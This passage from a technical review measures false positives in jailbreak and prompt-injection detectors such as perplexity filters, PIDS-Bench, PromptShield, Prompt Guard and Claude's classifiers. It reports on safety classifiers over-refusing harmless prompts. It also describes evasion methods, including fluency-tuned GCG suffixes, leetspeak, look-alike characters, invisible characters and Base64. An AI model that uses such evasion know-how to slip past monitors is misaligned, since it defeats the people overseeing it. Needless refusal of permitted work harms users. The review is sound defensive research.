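Alon and Kamfonas also used GPT-2, to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 prompts with GCG suffixes and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, and the best single threshold was 997, low enough to flag the misspelt film review. Some ordinary prompts had a perplexity ten times as high as the attacks. The ordinary prompts with high perplexity were often single words or short phrases, especially ones with non-English text, mathematics, code, misspellings or odd symbols.

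Alon and Kamfonas call false positives a significant challenge, though their results imply a low overall rate. They report F2, which combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall. At a threshold of 400, their F2 of 87.0% on GCG attacks implies a false-positive rate of roughly 1%, assuming nearly all the attacks exceeded the threshold. But most of their ordinary prompts are instructions and questions from published datasets. The rate could be much higher for people who send short messages in other languages, and they don't report it separately.

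Prompt length can be combined with perplexity to reduce false positives. A GCG suffix makes a prompt long, whereas many of the ordinary prompts with very high perplexity were short. A classifier that used both features reached an F2 of 99.1% on GCG attacks, compared with 91.6% for a perplexity threshold of 1,000, but it caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. Masking could undermine this approach, because a long harmless prompt full of placeholders would also have high perplexity, like an attack.

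*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) measured false positives on AlpacaEval's general user requests. It set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity among AdvBench's plain harmful requests, without using harmless prompts. The filter caught practically every GCG attack but also flagged 6.3% of the AlpacaEval requests, averaged over five models. At that rate, the service with 1,000,000 prompts in the earlier example would block about 63,000 harmless ones. A second version checks each stretch of ten tokens and flags the prompt if any stretch is too improbable. It flagged 8.9% of the requests on average, and 16% with one of the models. *Baseline Defenses* calls dropping this many harmless prompts untenable and suggests passing improbable prompts to further checks instead.

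Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, tried to separate isolated rare words from attacks. Their detector often flagged the first token of a text, which is hard to predict because nothing precedes it, so they excluded that token. For the rest, the detector labels each token as normal ($c_i=0$) or adversarial ($c_i=1$) and chooses the labels that minimise

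$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[(1-c_i)\log p_{0,i}+c_i\log p_{1,i}\big]+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}|c_{i+1}-c_i|+\mu\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i .$$

Here $p_{0,i}$ is the token's probability under the language model, and $p_{1,i}$ is its probability under random sampling from the printable vocabulary. The $\lambda$ term penalises each switch between normal and adversarial tokens. By default, $\lambda=20$ and $\mu=-1$.

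Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 printable tokens and a placeholder has a probability of one in a billion. Labelling one placeholder adversarial lowers the total by about 10.9, but switching into and out of that label in the middle of the prompt adds 40. The detector therefore flags four such placeholders in a row but not three, and it ignores widely scattered ones. This should make it more tolerant of random masking than a filter that looks for the single most improbable token. Hu and colleagues separated 107 attacked prompts perfectly from 107 clean ones, but the clean prompts were plain harmful requests without a suffix, so the test doesn't cover code, other languages or text with gaps.

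Choosing one threshold for all traffic is difficult. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics have naturally high perplexity and could cause many false positives.

Attackers can make their prompts more probable. In *Baseline Defenses*, adding a small reward for fluency to GCG produced prompts that almost always got past the plain filter, and 20% got past the version that checks stretches of the prompt. Pratap and colleagues tested jailbreaks written in ordinary language and recorded no perplexity alarms in 3,000 runs at five thresholds.

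Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, chose 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities match those of fluent suffix attacks. Half came from a multilingual set of questions. On Llama 2, using perplexity to tell the attacks from these prompts gave an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Because they matched the prompts deliberately, the figure doesn't describe ordinary traffic, but it confirms that many natural prompts are as improbable as modern attacks.

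Their own detector tracks entropy, which is the model's uncertainty about the next token before reading it. It adds up how far each value is above or below the typical value for the service's fixed instructions, resets the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative, and flags the prompt if the sum crosses a threshold. A single odd word causes a brief spike, while a suffix causes a sustained rise. The detector reached an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best perplexity filter. If its precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.82 would mean flagging 18% of these harmless prompts.

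### Unfamiliar text can also score low

A trained classifier has no explicit rule against improbable text. Training adjusts its scores on the examples it receives but does not constrain its scores on text unlike them. Masked text is out-of-distribution for a detector trained only on whole prompts, so its scores on masked text are unreliable and could be too high or too low.

Biswas (2026) found in *Confidently Wrong* that detectors can score attacks too low. Biswas set the thresholds of ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 so that each flagged about 1% of one set of benign prompts, then tested them on several kinds of attack. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of the attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. They gave the missed attacks an average probability of 1% or less of being malicious. Biswas attributes the misses to the detectors' reliance on harmful-sounding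 content. If that is right, masking such content could make these detectors more confident that a prompt is safe.

Detectors can also flag harmless data that software tools return to AI agents. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 66.9% of harmless tool outputs in JSON, a structured data format full of brackets and quotation marks. The flagged outputs contained no instructions. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the outputs from the same benchmark, so the unusual look of the text can't explain the false positives alone.

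### The effect of the gap itself

To find out why a classifier made a decision, researchers often hide part of the input and record how the output changes. They usually assume that hiding a part only removes the information in it. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) challenged this assumption for image classifiers. Masking a small part of an image could make a common type of classifier choose the wrong label, whichever part was masked. The classifier seemed to rely more on the pattern of the mask than on the visible picture. This shift is called missingness bias, and it is caused by the gap or placeholder rather than by the loss of what it hides.

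Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure it by comparing how often the classifier gives each label with and without masking. If $p_c$ is the share of whole inputs that receive label $c$ and $q_c$ the share of masked inputs that do, the bias is

$$\sum_c q_c\log\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

If a detector flags 2% of benign prompts when they are whole and 10% when words are missing, the bias is about 0.084. If the rate instead fell from 10% to 2%, the bias would be about 0.051. The bias is never negative, so it doesn't show whether masking raised or lowered the number of false alarms. It is also zero if masking causes as many false alarms as it removes. A defender needs the change in the false-positive rate, and preferably a list of the prompts whose verdicts changed.

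In one of Sridhar and colleagues' examples, a classifier correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but labels the scan healthy after they black out irrelevant regions, although the tumour is still visible. A prompt detector with a similar bias towards "benign" would produce fewer false positives on masked prompts but miss more attacks.

They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of medical questions, replacing words with the string "UNKWORDS". Even after they fine-tuned the model on questions with about half the words hidden, the bias was 0.17 on one set and 0.15 on the other. After the same treatment, the bias was at most 0.027 on three sets of medical images. Across their experiments, the severity of the bias depended strongly on how much of the input they hid. Because the model was answering questions rather than detecting attacks, the result supports the existence of the bias in language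 models but doesn't show which way it would shift a detector's predictions.

How strange a placeholder looks depends on the model. BERT-type encoders learn by filling gaps, so their vocabulary includes an entry for MASK. Most generative models learn to predict the next token and have no such entry, so their tokenisers split "[MASK]" into ordinary pieces, and the result resembles an unfilled template.

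Even if an encoder was trained to fill gaps in text, a detector built from it may not handle masked prompts well. Developers usually fine-tune the encoder on whole prompts, so the layer that produces the verdict may never have received a masked one. ProtectAI v2's base model, DeBERTa-v3, was trained to spot words that a helper network had swapped in, rather than to fill gaps. That training might make a detector more sensitive to words that don't fit, though this is a guess.

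Deleting words instead of masking them avoids the foreign symbol but leaves broken grammar. Sridhar and colleagues tried deletion on text, following a 2021 study by Peter Hase and colleagues. They also tried comparable substitutes for images and tables. These methods reduced the bias inconsistently.

### Encoded text

Base64 is a standard way to write any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Email programs use it for attachments, and attackers use it to hide requests from filters. If a detector's training data contains Base64 mainly in attacks, the encoding itself becomes a good predictor of the label, just as a trigger word does. The detector could then flag a harmless attachment without decoding it.

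This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Confirming it would require counting the encoded harmless text in the training data and measuring the false-positive rate on such text. Training on obfuscated safe text, as with HiveTraceGuard-Pro, should weaken the association, but whether it reduces false positives on harmless Base64 would need a separate test.

Another remedy is to decode the text before judging it. The detector in *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) attempts this when an input is long enough and a large enough share of its characters belong to the Base64 alphabet. That alphabet includes every English letter, so many long English prompts would meet the condition too. If decoding fails, the detector keeps the original text. As written, the rule decodes only the whole input, so if a user asks "What does this string mean?" and then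 pastes encoded text, the classifier will probably receive the string still encoded.

### Guessing what a gap hides

A general language model used to judge prompts may also guess at the missing words. "Explain how to make a MASK at home" could be about a cake or a bomb. Whether a gap should raise suspicion depends on whether the user or the detection system put it there.

Suppose one in 1,000 such requests is harmful. Users hide the key word in half of the harmful requests and in one in 1,000 of the harmless ones. When a request arrives with the word hidden, the probability that it is harmful is

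$$\frac{0.001\times0.5}{0.001\times0.5+0.999\times0.001}\approx 0.33 .$$

The user's decision to hide the word is strong evidence here. If the defender hid the word at random, the gap isn't evidence, and the probability stays at one in 1,000. A judge that receives only the masked sentence can't distinguish the two cases. The defender could state in the judge's instructions that the service removed words at random, which might reduce false positives. That wouldn't help an employee who replaces clients' names with "[REDACTED]" before pasting a contract, because the user did make those gaps.

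It is unclear whether judges reason this way. In Candogan and colleagues' tests of SmoothLLM, Llama 2 refused damaged harmless questions far more often than GPT-4o-mini did, but perhaps only because it couldn't read them.

Lek and colleagues provide evidence for a simpler mechanism. They extended their test, which reveals a prompt from left to right, to a set of prompts. When a suspicious phrase appeared, the safety models' scores for "unsafe" often jumped from low to near certainty. A model that reacts so strongly to a visible phrase can raise a false alarm without inferring anything about the hidden text.

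### One prompt, two opposed effects

Masking can lower a harmless prompt's score by hiding a trigger word, but it can also raise the score by adding an unusual placeholder. The earlier example, "Please ignore the typo and translate the letter", had an invented score of 0.20, which is −1.39 in log-odds, the scale on which many classifiers add up evidence. Suppose "ignore" contributes 1.2, while "typo" contributes −0.9 because it shows that the user wants to ignore a harmless mistake. Suppose also that "letter" contributes −0.3 and any placeholder adds 0.8.

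| Hidden word | Effect of losing the word | Effect of the placeholder | New log-odds | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | −1.39 | 0.20 |
| ignore | −1.2 | +0.8 | −1.79 | 0.14 |
| letter | +0.3 | +0.8 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| typo | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.31 | 0.58 |

Hiding the trigger word "ignore" lowers the score, but hiding "typo" pushes it over the threshold of 0.5. If the placeholder added 1.5 instead, hiding "ignore" would also raise the score, to 0.25. Masking lowers the score only if the hidden word contributed more suspicion than the placeholder adds. Random masks usually cover words that contribute little, so even a small placeholder effect could raise the scores of most copies. Under a flag-if-any rule, the copy without "typo" is enough to block the prompt.

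None of the experiments described so far measured how the placeholder affects ordinary benign prompts. Kumar and colleagues came close when they checked safe prompts with and without erasing. But they deleted words instead of replacing them, and because they flagged a prompt if any version of it was flagged, erasing couldn't reduce false positives. When Li and colleagues deleted trigger words, false positives fell. The claim that masking raises false positives on benign text in general is therefore an inference. It is well supported for particular detectors and rules, but a detector biased towards "benign" would be an exception.

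An experimenter could test whether masking itself makes text look suspicious by scoring each benign prompt four ways: whole, with a word deleted, with that word replaced by a placeholder, and with it replaced by a natural substitute. Comparing the placeholder and substitute scores would separate the effect of an odd-looking placeholder from the effect of losing the original word.

### Thresholds and training for masked text

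The simplest remedy is to set the threshold using masked benign prompts, with the same masks and decision rule as in deployment. If the rule flags a prompt when any of its masked copies exceeds the threshold, the defender records the highest score among each benign prompt's copies. To get a 1% false-positive rate, the defender sets the threshold so that 1% of those highest scores exceed it.

How much recall the detector loses from this depends less on the average size of the gap than on how much it varies between prompts. If every placeholder adds 0.8 to the log-odds of attacks and benign prompts alike, raising the threshold by 0.8 undoes the effect and recall stays the same. If the gap adds 0.2 to some benign prompts and 3 to others, the threshold has to be high enough for the worst cases, and the detector will miss more attacks.

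Sridhar and colleagues instead keep the model fixed and fit a small linear correction to its outputs, which makes its predictions on masked inputs match those on whole inputs. They recommend a separate correction for each proportion of masked words. The method reduced the bias and often did better than retraining the whole model.

For a detector with a single log-odds score, such a correction is a straight line. If the line slopes upwards, it keeps the prompts in the same order, so it has the same effect as moving the threshold. Separate lines are still useful when some copies have more gaps than others. A defender should also leave disguised attacks out of the fitting data, because the detector may miss an attack in the whole prompt but catch it in the masked copies. Fitting the copies' scores to match the whole prompt's score would then remove the benefit of masking.

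Training the detector on masked benign text can do more, because it can change how prompts rank by score. Results from Kumar and colleagues' detector, which was trained on fragments, and from Defensive Dual Masking suggest that seeing gaps in training helps. The training must also include masked attacks, or the detector may learn that a gap means "benign". The benefit may also be limited to the kind of gap used in training, just as the extra training in *PIDS-Bench* helped much less on prompts from outside sources.

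### LLaDA-Guard

LLaDA-Guard, a detector by Lek and colleagues, goes further by making masking part of the judgement. They fine-tuned a masked diffusion language model on 40,000 examples, half of them safe, with random parts of the text hidden.

The detector's score depends on how much more probable the prompt's words are under the label "unsafe" than under "safe". LLaDA-Guard estimates both probabilities from three random sets of hidden tokens, each covering 15% of the prompt. If $M$ is the judged text, $S_k$ the $k$-th hidden set and $V_k$ everything left visible, the estimated log-probability of the text under label $y$ is

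$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|M|}{|S_k|}\sum_{i\in S_k}\log p(x_i\mid x_{V_k},y),$$

with $K=3$. The fraction $|M|/|S_k|$ scales up the result from the hidden words to the whole text.

With three sets of 15%, the calculation directly scores only about 39% of a prompt's words, so the verdict depends partly on which words the masks cover. In the earlier example of a harmless 20-word request, the other 19 words together outweighed "override". But there is about a 39% chance that at least one set includes "override", and if one does, scaling up makes the estimated score positive and LLaDA-Guard would flag the request. Real prompts must spread their evidence more evenly than this invented one, because LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the 339 harmless sentences in NotInject. With a sample of that size, the true false-positive rate for similar text could still be as high as about 1%.

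Masking may have little to do with this result. ShieldGemma, a safety model that reads whole prompts, also flagged none of the sentences. Llama Guard 3 flagged one, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard five each, and Granite Guardian 20. All of these models are built to detect harmful content, and a harmless sentence about ignoring a warning contains none, even if it includes trigger words. Lek and colleagues don't report how many prompt injections LLaDA-Guard catches, so its usefulness against them is unknown. On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, LLaDA-Guard flagged 12%, compared with 23% for WildGuard and 5% for Llama Guard 3.

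LLaDA-Guard seems to work well when tokens are hidden. On a validation set, its ability to rank unsafe text above safe text barely changed as the share of hidden tokens rose to 40%. But unlike erase-and-check, it never judges a text without the hidden words. A low false-positive rate for LLaDA-Guard is therefore weak evidence of a low rate for a conventional detector that receives masked copies.

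Lek and colleagues also had the same model predict "safe" or "unsafe" directly, without reconstruction. Its average F1 on five datasets was 0.79, compared with 0.86 with reconstruction. The comparison favours reconstruction because the model was fine-tuned for that task and not for predicting the label. They didn't test the direct version on NotInject or PHTest. To isolate reconstruction's effect on false positives, they would have to fine-tune a second copy of the model to predict the label and test both copies on the same harmless prompts.

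## False positives in benchmarks and deployed detectors

A detector can do very well on text resembling its training data and still block many harmless prompts. Yusuf Khalid Shire and Sang-Chul Kim designed *PIDS-Bench* to expose this problem. They tested seven detectors on an ordinary test set and on harder sets, which include 1,472 harmless prompts about security and related topics and 405 disguised attacks. Developers of deployed detectors report much lower false-positive rates, but they measure them on very different text.

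### What F1 leaves out

Developers often summarise a detector's accuracy as F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls as a detector misses more attacks or raises more false alarms. The ordinary test set in *PIDS-Bench* has 2,070 attacks and 1,848 benign prompts. The best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa encoder, had an F1 of 0.988, which works out to roughly 26 missed attacks and 23 false alarms.

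F1 doesn't count the benign prompts that a detector correctly lets through, so it depends heavily on how common attacks are in the test set. If only one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, the same detector's precision would be 0.07 and its F1 about 0.13. F1 also doesn't measure how a detector performs on kinds of benign text that the test set lacks, and most of the benign prompts in this test set are paraphrases of general chatbot instructions.

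### Seven detectors on harmless security prompts

Shire and Kim trained three of the seven detectors themselves on 27,093 prompts. The simplest is a logistic regression on weighted counts of words and word pairs, and the other two are DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They trained each five times with different random seeds and averaged the results. The other four are public models run with their default settings: ProtectAI v2, deepset's injection classifier, Prompt Guard 2 and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3.

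Of the 1,472 hard benign prompts, 872 come from three public collections of chatbot prompts and conversations. A filter selected them because they mention subjects such as security, instructions or system prompts, not because a detector had flagged them. The other 600 were written for the benchmark to resemble attacks without containing one, and include security lessons, fiction and technical documentation.

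| Detector | F1, ordinary test set | External benign prompts flagged | Curated benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| deepset | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |

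The detector with the highest F1 flagged nearly a third of the external prompts. Labelling errors can't account for much of this. One annotator checked 200 of the hard prompts and found three that weren't clearly benign, and a second annotator agreed on all but one. A list of suspicious phrases, which the benchmark includes for reference, performed worse than the trained detectors, matching 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test set and 22.9% of the hard benign prompts.

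Shire and Kim suggest that training specifically on injections causes over-defence, because Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, which they class as general safety models, flagged fewer hard prompts than their own detectors did. The evidence is weak. Meta built Prompt Guard 2 to detect attempts to override instructions, so it is an injection detector too. So is ProtectAI v2, which flagged the fewest external prompts. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 also caught only 37% and 42% of the attacks in the ordinary test set, so they may flag fewer prompts of all kinds.

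The benchmark also includes benign text from four specialised fields. DistilBERT flagged at most 3% of the medical, financial and programming texts, but 25% of the legal texts, which come from cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The legal rate had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across five training runs that differed only in their random seeds. On programming text, DistilBERT caught only 44% of attacks.

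### Trying every threshold

Raising the threshold may not fix these false positives. Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 for their three trained detectors, but no threshold in any training run gave an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test set while flagging at most 10% of the external benign prompts. When F1 was at least 0.95, the lowest false-positive rates averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT, and the word-count model's lowest was 24.1%.

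Changing the threshold does little to reduce false positives on hard benign prompts, because the detectors give many of these prompts very high scores. In one training run, DeBERTa scored 32% of them at 0.9 or above and 63% at 0.1 or below, so moving the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 changes the verdict on only about 5%. Recalibrating the scores doesn't help either, because it keeps the prompts in the same order.

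The result depends on requiring a high F1. A developer willing to miss about a fifth of attacks could lower DistilBERT's false-positive rate on all the hard benign prompts to 5%. But Shire and Kim had to use the labels of those same prompts to find the right threshold, and a developer wouldn't have labels for future traffic.

### Why extra benign examples help only with curated prompts

Shire and Kim then added 419 hard benign examples to the training data and retrained the two encoders. DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on curated prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on external ones. DistilBERT's rate fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on curated prompts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on external ones, though its external drop could be due to variation between training runs.

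This is probably because the added examples are curated and resemble the test prompts, which are also curated. A detector can learn to recognise that style as benign without getting better at distinguishing a discussion of an attack from an attack. The number of examples doesn't seem to be the problem, since using 100, 200, 300 or all 419 made no consistent difference to the external rate.

The prompts that DeBERTa flagged suggest what is missing from its training data. It flagged 59% of external prompts with phrasing such as "act as" or "imagine you are", compared with 25% of the rest. It also flagged 37% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, compared with 18% from OpenAssistant and 5% from Dolly. The benign training data contain paraphrases from OpenAssistant and Dolly but nothing from LMSYS. Phrasing explains only part of the difference between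 sources. Adding examples that resemble the external prompts might therefore work better, though Shire and Kim haven't tested this.

### Disguised attacks and restructured benign prompts

The 405 disguised attacks use leetspeak (such as "1gn0re" for "ignore"), look-alike letters from other alphabets, or invisible characters. Shire and Kim report each detector's recall for the three disguises combined, so good results on two could hide a weakness against the third. The three trained detectors caught over 96% of these attacks, but their training data included the same kinds of disguise.

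This set contains only attacks, so it can't measure how often a detector flags harmless text with the same disguises. A detector that flagged every prompt containing leetspeak, look-alike letters or invisible characters would get perfect recall here, but it would also block anyone who pasted text with a stray invisible character. Three of the four public detectors caught a slightly larger share of disguised attacks than of ordinary ones. ProtectAI v2, for example, caught 90.6% of disguised attacks and 85.8% of ordinary ones. The disguise itself may make the detectors more likely to flag a prompt, or the disguised attacks may have been easier to detect anyway. Applying the same disguises to benign prompts would distinguish the two explanations.

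Shire and Kim restructured each of 333 hard benign prompts from the benchmark in three ways: they put it inside a JSON data field, padded it with other text, or added an opening that resembles a system prompt.

| Detector | Disguised attacks caught | Hard benign prompts flagged | Restructured benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 96.5% | 40.9% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT | 98.8% | 47.0% | 78.3% |
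| DeBERTa | 98.7% | 38.3% | 81.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 90.6% | 21.6% | 45.2% |
| deepset | 97.0% | 80.4% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 32.3% | 15.1% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 48.4% | 18.0% | 22.2% |

All seven detectors flagged a larger share of the restructured prompts, and the rate roughly doubled or more for four of them. DeBERTa flagged 92% of the prompts with the added opening, 80% of the padded ones and 72% of those in JSON. The added opening might reasonably look like an injection, but converting a prompt to JSON changes only its format.

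The comparison isn't exact, because Shire and Kim don't give the rates for the 333 prompts before restructuring, and those prompts may already have looked more suspicious than the other hard ones. The alterations also add text rather than mask it. Still, the increase across all seven detectors is evidence that changing a benign prompt without changing its intent can make false positives more likely, at least when the prompt already resembles an attack.

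### PromptShield and very low false-positive rates

The 10% false-positive target in *PIDS-Bench* is far too lenient for most services. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) aim for between 0.05% and 1%, partly because of the base-rate problem. They also note that a company screening all the traffic to its model handles both ordinary conversations and prompts assembled by applications. An application may insert a web page or email containing an injection, but people chatting with a model have little reason to inject instructions against themselves, so almost every alarm on a conversation is false.

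They built a benchmark from both kinds of traffic and trained detectors on separate sources. The table shows the percentage of injections each detector caught with its threshold set to give a particular false-positive rate. A dash means no useful threshold reached that rate.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% | Recall at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8 | 65.3 | 47.5 |
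| PromptShield, DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2 | 31.5 | – |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.874 | 12.8 | 9.4 | 1.5 |
| PIGuard | 0.765 | 20.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0 | 0 | – |

The best detector had an AUROC of 0.998 but still missed over half of the injections at the strictest setting. Prompt Guard 1 had a higher AUROC than PIGuard but caught fewer injections at a 1% false-positive rate, so AUROC can rank detectors in the wrong order for a service that needs few false alarms.

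At its default threshold of 0.5, Prompt Guard 1 caught 22.8% of injections and flagged 2.9% of benign prompts. Jacob and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to lower the false-positive rate to about 1%. *PIDS-Bench* tuned its thresholds in steps of 0.002, which would skip from 0.998 to 1 and miss a threshold like 0.99988. If its full threshold search used the same steps, it may also have missed settings with fewer false positives.

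Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that they should have set their thresholds on separate validation data rather than the evaluation data. The strictest results are also based on very few errors. Even if all of the roughly 24,000 evaluation prompts had been benign, a false-positive rate of 0.05% would mean only 12 false alarms.

They also trained a version without any conversational data. Including those data significantly reduced false positives on conversations from other sources, including LMSYS, which the training data didn't contain. This suggests that the approach *PIDS-Bench* didn't test may help, although these were ordinary conversations, not ones selected for security topics. At the strictest threshold, however, the extra training reduced recall on application prompts from 70.9% to 53.7%.

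### Meta's figures for Prompt Guard

In its documentation for *Prompt-Guard-86M*, the first version of Prompt Guard, Meta reports false-positive rates of 0.4% and 0.8% on data from the same sources as the training data. The rate rose to 3.9% on an unfamiliar set of English prompts and 5.3% on a multilingual version of that set. Meta warns that these figures won't precisely match results on real traffic, and recommends a higher threshold or further training where a rate of 3% to 5% is too high.

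In other tests of the same model, Prompt Guard 1, false positive rates ranged from 2.9%, measured by Jacob and colleagues, to 69% and 73% on ordinary benign text in two studies described earlier. Differences in how testers handled the model's labels may explain part of this range. The model labels text as benign, a jailbreak or an injection. The injection label covers any instruction that seems out of place, and Meta recommends using it only for third-party content because users' messages to a chatbot normally consist of instructions. Testers who count it for user prompts may therefore get many more false positives.

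Version 2 has no separate injection label because, according to Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the category was "too broad to be useful". It flags only explicit attempts to override instructions, which may be why it missed so many attacks in *PIDS-Bench*. Meta's *Prompt Guard* page tells developers to switch to this version.

Meta also changed the training to reduce false positives on unfamiliar text, penalising the detector for large negative "energy" on benign prompts. Energy becomes more negative as the detector's raw scores grow, so the penalty discourages extreme confidence about benign training examples. On Meta's private benchmark, recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.2% with version 1 to 97.5%, while AUROC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998. Meta credits the penalty for the higher recall, but it also expanded the training data and changed the tokeniser, so the comparison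 doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. The documentation doesn't give a false-positive rate at the default threshold.

*Prompt Guard*, a Mozilla.ai documentation page, reports its own measurement of a 3.2% false-positive rate for version 2 on the harmless trigger-word sentences in NotInject. That rate matches 3 false alarms in 95 sentences but no whole number out of the full 339, so the test probably used a subset. With 95 sentences, the true rate could be from about 1% to 9%.

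Meta's advice for long texts can raise false positives in much the same way as checking many altered copies. Both versions process at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta tells developers to split longer prompts into segments and scan them all. A document of 10,000 tokens needs 20 segments. If one flagged segment is enough to block the document and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the document has about an 18% chance of being wrongly blocked. A threshold chosen for short prompts may therefore be too low for long documents.

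### Refusal rates for Claude's classifiers

Anthropic protects its Claude models with classifiers that screen for harmful content, in particular help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation. Claude generated the training examples from written rules about which content to allow or forbid. In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, the classifiers cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

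An early prototype resisted thousands of hours of attacks by volunteers, but Anthropic acknowledges that it refused too many harmless queries. The improved version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's free and paid users. The increase wasn't statistically significant.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries during one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, the successor would refuse about 500 of every million harmless queries, compared with 3,800 at the earlier rate of 0.38%. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes the 0.05% as a share of all production traffic instead, which makes little difference if nearly all traffic is harmless. Anthropic measured all these rates itself.

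The newer system works in two stages. A small classifier called a probe screens every exchange by reading Claude's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. When the probe flags an exchange, a second stage combines it with a more powerful classifier that reads both the prompt and the answer. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it only sends exchanges to the second. If it flagged 5% of harmless exchanges and the second stage refused 1% of those, the overall false-positive rate would be 0.05%. Unlike a flag-if-any rule, this system blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. The drawback is that an attack the probe misses never reaches the second stage.

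Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts to break the newer system over more than 1,700 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked across all the target questions. The newer system adds about 1% extra computation, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

### Whether these systems alter the prompts they check

None of the published descriptions of PromptShield, Prompt Guard or Anthropic's classifiers mentions masking or perturbing incoming prompts. The closest step is Meta's modification of the tokeniser in Prompt Guard 2 to resist inserted spaces and fragmented words. This is meant to undo an attacker's changes to the prompt, not to add new ones as masking does.

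Two of the developers do alter text during training. Jacob and colleagues inserted extra line breaks at three places in their training examples and found this helped. Anthropic translated its synthetic prompts into other languages and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. These prompts covered both allowed and forbidden content, much as HiveTraceGuard-Pro's obfuscated examples did.

Claude's low refusal rates show that a detector can work with few false positives without testing altered copies of the prompt. Anthropic hasn't published a comparison with masking switched on, so these rates don't measure how many more false positives masking would cause.

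### Stress tests and real traffic

The table brings together the published rates, with the text and the people or organisation behind each measurement.

| System | Benign text | Measured by | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | Same sources as training data | Meta | 0.4% and 0.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | Unfamiliar English and multilingual prompts | Meta | 3.9% and 5.3% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | Conversations and application prompts | Jacob and colleagues | 2.9% |
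| Prompt Guard 2 | Sentences with trigger words | Mozilla.ai | 3.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Hard benign prompts | Shire and Kim | 15.1% |
| Claude's classifiers, first generation | Real traffic | Anthropic | 0.38 points added |
| Claude's classifiers, second generation | Real traffic | Anthropic | 0.05% |

The main reason for the gap between stress tests and real traffic is the choice of text. A stress test consists mostly of prompts that are hard to classify, while such prompts may be rare in a general service. If a share $q$ of benign traffic is hard, the overall false-positive rate is

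$$F=q\,F_{\text{hard}}+(1-q)\,F_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

The DeBERTa detector in *PIDS-Bench* flagged 31.4% of the external hard prompts and 1.2% of ordinary benign ones. If 1% of a service's benign traffic resembled the hard prompts, the overall false positive rate would be about 1.5%, and those prompts would cause a fifth of the false alarms. In a support tool for security engineers, where the share might be 20%, the overall rate would be about 7%. Shire and Kim warn that their results don't predict the rate in any particular service.

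The systems also detect different things. Anthropic's classifiers target a narrow range of dangerous knowledge, so most conversations are far from the decision boundary. An injection detector has to judge text full of instructions, and most prompts fit that description. The 0.05% rate therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's classifiers would do better than Prompt Guard 2 on the same hard prompts.

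Some users may also face a much higher false-positive rate than the average. If 1% of Claude's harmless traffic concerned laboratory chemistry or biology, and all the false positives occurred there, the refusal rate for those users would be 5%. Long tasks also make a false refusal more likely. An agent that makes 200 exchanges, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a false refusal, has about a 10% chance of at least one.
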